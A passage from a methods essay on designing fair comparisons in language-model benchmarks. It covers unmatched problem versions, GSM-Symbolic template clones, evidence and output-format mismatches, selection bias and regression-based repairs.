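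The differences in the table could also be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 17.3-point gap has a standard error of 5.6, and the 30-point gap has one of at least 4.6. The 12.7-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of at least 7.2, so it would not be significant at the 5% level. The differences for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 would not be significant either. Chance is a less likely explanation for the held-out worlds, where Claude Opus 4.6's gap was 26 points on the shared problems and about 4 on the others.

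The best fix is to create the missing versions. Hiding the order in 150 problems and revealing it in the other 150 would give a fully matched set of 400 and require 300 more runs per model.

Without those runs, a researcher should report the results on the shared problems first and then calculate how far the missing results could change the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 fitted 160 problems with the order and has no result with the order for 150 others, so its total for all 400 lies between 160 and 310. Without the order, it lies between 104 and 254. The effect across all 400 problems is therefore between −23.5 and +51.5 percentage points.

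The range is 75 points wide, equal to the percentage of problems that lack one of the two versions. That is too wide to be useful, but if 380 of the 400 problems had both versions, the range would be only 5 points wide. Assumptions can also narrow it. For example, if knowing the order never made the model do worse, the effect would be at least 7.5 points. But that assumption is doubtful for this benchmark, because the scorer accepts more formulas when the order is hidden.

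A matched subset is often small, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formulas give error bars that are too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred problems. For 100 matched problems, an exact test on the pairs whose two results differ is safer.

### The same template with different numbers

A template fixes the steps of a problem and leaves blanks for details such as names and numbers. Two questions from one template are separate draws, even though they look like a matched pair.

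The best-known benchmark of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 new questions from each. The paper compared 25 models' scores on the originals and the 5,000 new questions. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 88% to 82.1% and Gemma 2 9B's from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the originals in training, and hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

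The score could also have dropped because the new numbers were harder to work with. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) examined the one template that the original paper printed in full. In it, a child has several kinds of toys, and the solver must work out how many are bouncy balls.

| Quantity | Original | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
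| All toys | 62 | 100–500 |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 |

The template can never produce the original question, because 62 and 14 are outside its ranges. To see how much this might matter, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models got additions of different sizes right. From this they predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations in the toy question correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. These results show that arithmetic could matter a lot for some models, though a single template isn't enough to determine how much of the overall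 drop came from it.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this and found that answers in the new set had somewhat more digits, but that models could handle numbers of that size. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. This small difference grows over several calculations. If a solution takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the share of solutions without an error falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic would then account for only about 2 points of that model's 7.9-point drop.

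The two groups also disagreed about the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the scores on the 50 new sets differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. But the original score comes from only 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini's 88 out of 100, a 95% interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes its average on the new questions. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions because they think a system that truly understood a question would solve every variant of it.

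Neither test used the fact that every new question shares a template with an original. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. The change in score was significant for 8 of the 20. About one in 20 would be significant by chance, so some of the drops are probably real, but the pattern is less general than the original paper implied.

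Długosz and colleagues also checked all the questions and confirmed that the numbers in the new ones were larger. They measured each question's *number load* by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. The original toy question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a load of 5.1, while a new draw with 60, 50, 90 and 300 has a load of 7.9. After they allowed for number load, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. There may still be an effect in those four, but it can no longer be distinguished from zero.

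These models are all now far behind the best, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But the design is still common, and the same doubt arises whenever someone tests a model on newly drawn numbers.

### Why clones differ in difficulty

Test designers call questions made from one template *item clones*. For example, *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (2014) describes a university homework system that gives students different numbers, graphs or scenarios for the same problem. Clones can vary in difficulty, so psychometricians, who study how tests measure ability, often estimate a range of difficulty for each template instead of a single value.

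The *GSM-Symbolic* results give a rough idea of how much a language model's success can vary between clones. Each of the 50 new sets contains one question from every template. If each set were 100 unrelated questions, Phi-3.5-mini's score would vary between sets with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Because all the sets use the same templates, differences between templates can't contribute, and the actual standard deviation was 3.4. The corresponding variances are about 14.7 and 11.4, so roughly four-fifths of the variation in whether this model solved a question remained after fixing the template. For Gemma 2 9B, the share was about half.

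Mirzadeh and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word, so this variation came almost entirely from the questions, not random sampling. Some clones may have been harder, or the models may have reacted erratically to small changes. In either case, using the same template removed much less noise than using the same problem would have.

The lamp puzzle shows how a new draw can change the difficulty even when the rule, format and number of rows stay the same. With the original table, a solver who knows only that at most three switches matter can expect to get at most six of the eight missing settings right. If the table instead shows the eight settings in which switches 2 and 4 are in the same position, only the true rule fits, and the solver can get all eight right.

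A designer measuring the effect of a hint can avoid this by drawing the numbers once and using them in both versions. That isn't possible when comparing a public question with a fresh one. In that case, the designer should make sure that the template can produce the original, draw new numbers of about the same size, and use several draws per template. Alternatively, the designer can change only the names, which keeps the arithmetic the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, scores stayed much closer to the originals when only the names changed.

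### The same problem with different evidence

Two versions can share a latent problem but give the system different evidence about it. This may have happened in the *Counterexample Audit*, a variant of the 100 shared problems in *ReplaySCM*.

Batzoglou made this variant to check whether wrong formulas that happened to fit the tables could explain the effect of hiding the order. He started from the variant with three or four extra tables and added more until every relevant combination of inputs appeared. He then collected wrong answers that still fitted, from the language models and two search programs, and added tables to rule them out. The finished problems have 14 tables on average and as many as 23, compared with 8 to 11 in the originals.

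None of the wrong answers he had found fitted the new tables. Every language model answer that fitted them also reproduced all the held-out worlds. The order still helped. Claude Opus 4.6 fitted 46 problems with it and 30 without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted 30 with it and 21 without it. Wrong formulas that fit by luck therefore can't fully explain the gap.

However, the search for wrong answers ran separately for each version. It may have found more in the version without the order, where more formulas are legal, and so added more tables there. Those tables would give the system more evidence, which should help it, but would also make the prompt longer, which might not, so the direction of the error is unclear.

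Batzoglou calls only two comparisons "pure disclosure pairs". Each compares a version with the order to one without it, the first when both have the original tables and the second when both have the same extra tables. Within each pair, the evidence is identical, but the set of legal answers still differs. The audit could meet the same standard by giving each version every table that the search had added to either one, which would lengthen both prompts equally.

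### The same problem with a different output format

Changing the output format can change a system's score even if its knowledge stays the same. The university homework system can turn a numeric question into a multiple-choice one for a printed exam. A student who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40% when writing numbers, but 55% when choosing among four options. If only the hinted version were multiple choice, a useless hint would seem to add 15 points.

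The format can also change the gap between two versions of a question, even when both versions use the same format. Długosz and colleagues gave each model eight worked examples before every question and rewrote those examples in four other formats. In two of these, the model wrote a short program and a computer ran it. For phi-2, the difference between old and new questions was significant with both formats that used ordinary sentences, but not with either that used programs. This fits the idea that the model's weakness was arithmetic, since the computer did the calculations for the programs. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply with the new sentence formats, and it often gave no answer, so its results with those formats are little evidence of how it handles new numbers.

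A designer who must choose one format should therefore pick one that the system handles reliably in both versions. Testing a second format on some of the problems can show whether the measured effect depends on the format.

### Which problems stay in the set

Even if every problem in the finished set has both versions, the way the designer selected the problems can distort the effect.

Some problems are hard to convert because removing a fact would leave them with no clear answer. Suppose that in 60 of 100 tasks, an agent can usually infer the missing fact, and withholding it lowers the score by 10 points. In the other 40, nobody could infer it, and withholding it would lower the score by 70. If the designer drops those 40 because they seem unfair, the measured effect is 10 points, although the average for all 100 is 34. Dropping them is reasonable if the purpose is to test inference, but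 the result then applies only to tasks in which the fact can be inferred. The designer should report how many tasks were dropped and how the system scored on their full versions.

Keeping only the problems that a system solved with all the information is more misleading, because it can create an effect where none exists. Suppose a system solves half of the problems in 90% of runs and the other half in 30%, and the fact withheld from the plain version makes no difference. If the designer runs the full version of 100 problems once and keeps those the system solves, 45 easy problems and 15 hard ones remain on average. The score on the full version is then 100% because the problems were selected that way. On the plain version, the system would solve 75% of the 60 problems on average, so the fact seems to be worth 25 points.

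This is *regression to the mean*. Some problems passed the filter because of a lucky run, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next run. The remedy is to rerun the full version after choosing the problems and to ignore the runs used to choose them. In this example, the new score on the full version would also be about 75%, and the false effect would disappear. Regression to the mean probably also explains part of GPT-5.2's drop in *LHAW*, which kept only tasks the model had already solved at least once.

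Part of the *GSM-Symbolic* debate involves the same kind of selection. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked at questions that Gemma 2 9B had solved in their original form and found that it sometimes failed when only the names were different. They argue that a true reasoner would never do this. The failures show that the model is inconsistent, but not that the new names made the questions harder. A model that is equally unreliable with every set of names would also fail some questions it had solved before and solve some it had failed. A useful check would be to select questions using one set of new names and measure the score with another. Rerunning the originals would not help, since a model that always picks the most probable word gives nearly the same answer each time.

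Selection can also happen after the runs, when researchers discard answers they can't read. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) took two famous logic puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, and replaced details such as the pets and drinks while keeping the logic the same. On one puzzle, the GPT models they tested went from nearly perfect on the original to close to guessing when all the categories were new. But Beyer and Reed excluded answers in the wrong format, which some of the other models often produced.

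Such exclusions can reverse a result if they are more common in one version. Suppose a system attempts 100 problems with a hint and the same 100 without it. With the hint, 95 answers are readable and 60 of those are correct. Without it, 60 are readable and 42 of those are correct. Among readable answers, accuracy is 63% with the hint and 70% without it, although the hint raised the number of correct answers from 42 to 60. Counting unreadable answers as wrong avoids this reversal. If answers are missing for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a lost file, the researcher can calculate bounds instead. For example, one of GPT-5.4's results without the order is missing from the Counterexample Audit. The model fitted 43 of the other 99 problems, so the full count is either 43 or 44.

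### Choosing a repair

A regression can combine matched and unmatched results, but the way it treats each problem's difficulty matters. The model that Długosz and colleagues used for the new numbers has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = u_i + \beta V + \lambda G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $u_i$ reflects how easy template $i$ is, $V$ is 1 for a new question and 0 for an original, and $G$ is the number load. The effect of interest is $\beta$, the change in log-odds between the originals and the new questions once template and number load are held fixed. In a disclosure experiment, $V$ would show whether the version reveals the fact, and $i$ would be the latent problem.

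If the researcher estimates a separate $u_i$ for every problem, the estimate of $\beta$ depends only on the matched problems, because $u_i$ can account for any score on a problem with only one version. The researcher can instead assume, as Długosz and colleagues did, that all the $u_i$ come from a single bell curve. Problems with one version then contribute too, which makes the estimate more precise. But this again assumes that the unmatched problems in the two groups are equally hard on average.

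That was no problem for Długosz and colleagues, because every template had an original question and new ones. But in *ReplaySCM*, it would pull Claude Opus 4.6's estimate away from the matched result and towards the gap between the unmatched problems. A researcher who uses this method there should add a term for the batch and report the matched result next to the combined one.

The table lists the mismatches, the signs that reveal them, and the repairs.

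| Mismatch | Visible sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems have only one version | The full set and the matched subset give different gaps | Make the missing versions, or report the matched subset first and give bounds for the whole set |
| Same template, different draw | The numbers differ in size, or the template can't produce the original | Use one draw in both versions, or use several draws with a term for each template and for number load |
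| Different evidence | One version has more tables or documents | Give both versions everything that either one has |
| Different output format | One version has more unreadable answers, or is easier to guess | Require the same output in both and count unreadable answers as wrong |
| Different length | Token counts differ between versions | Add a placebo version of the same length |
| Problems dropped because they were hard to convert | The final set is smaller than the original one | Report the number dropped and their scores on the full version |
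| Only solved problems kept | The score on the full version is at or near 100% | Run the full version again and ignore the runs used for selection |
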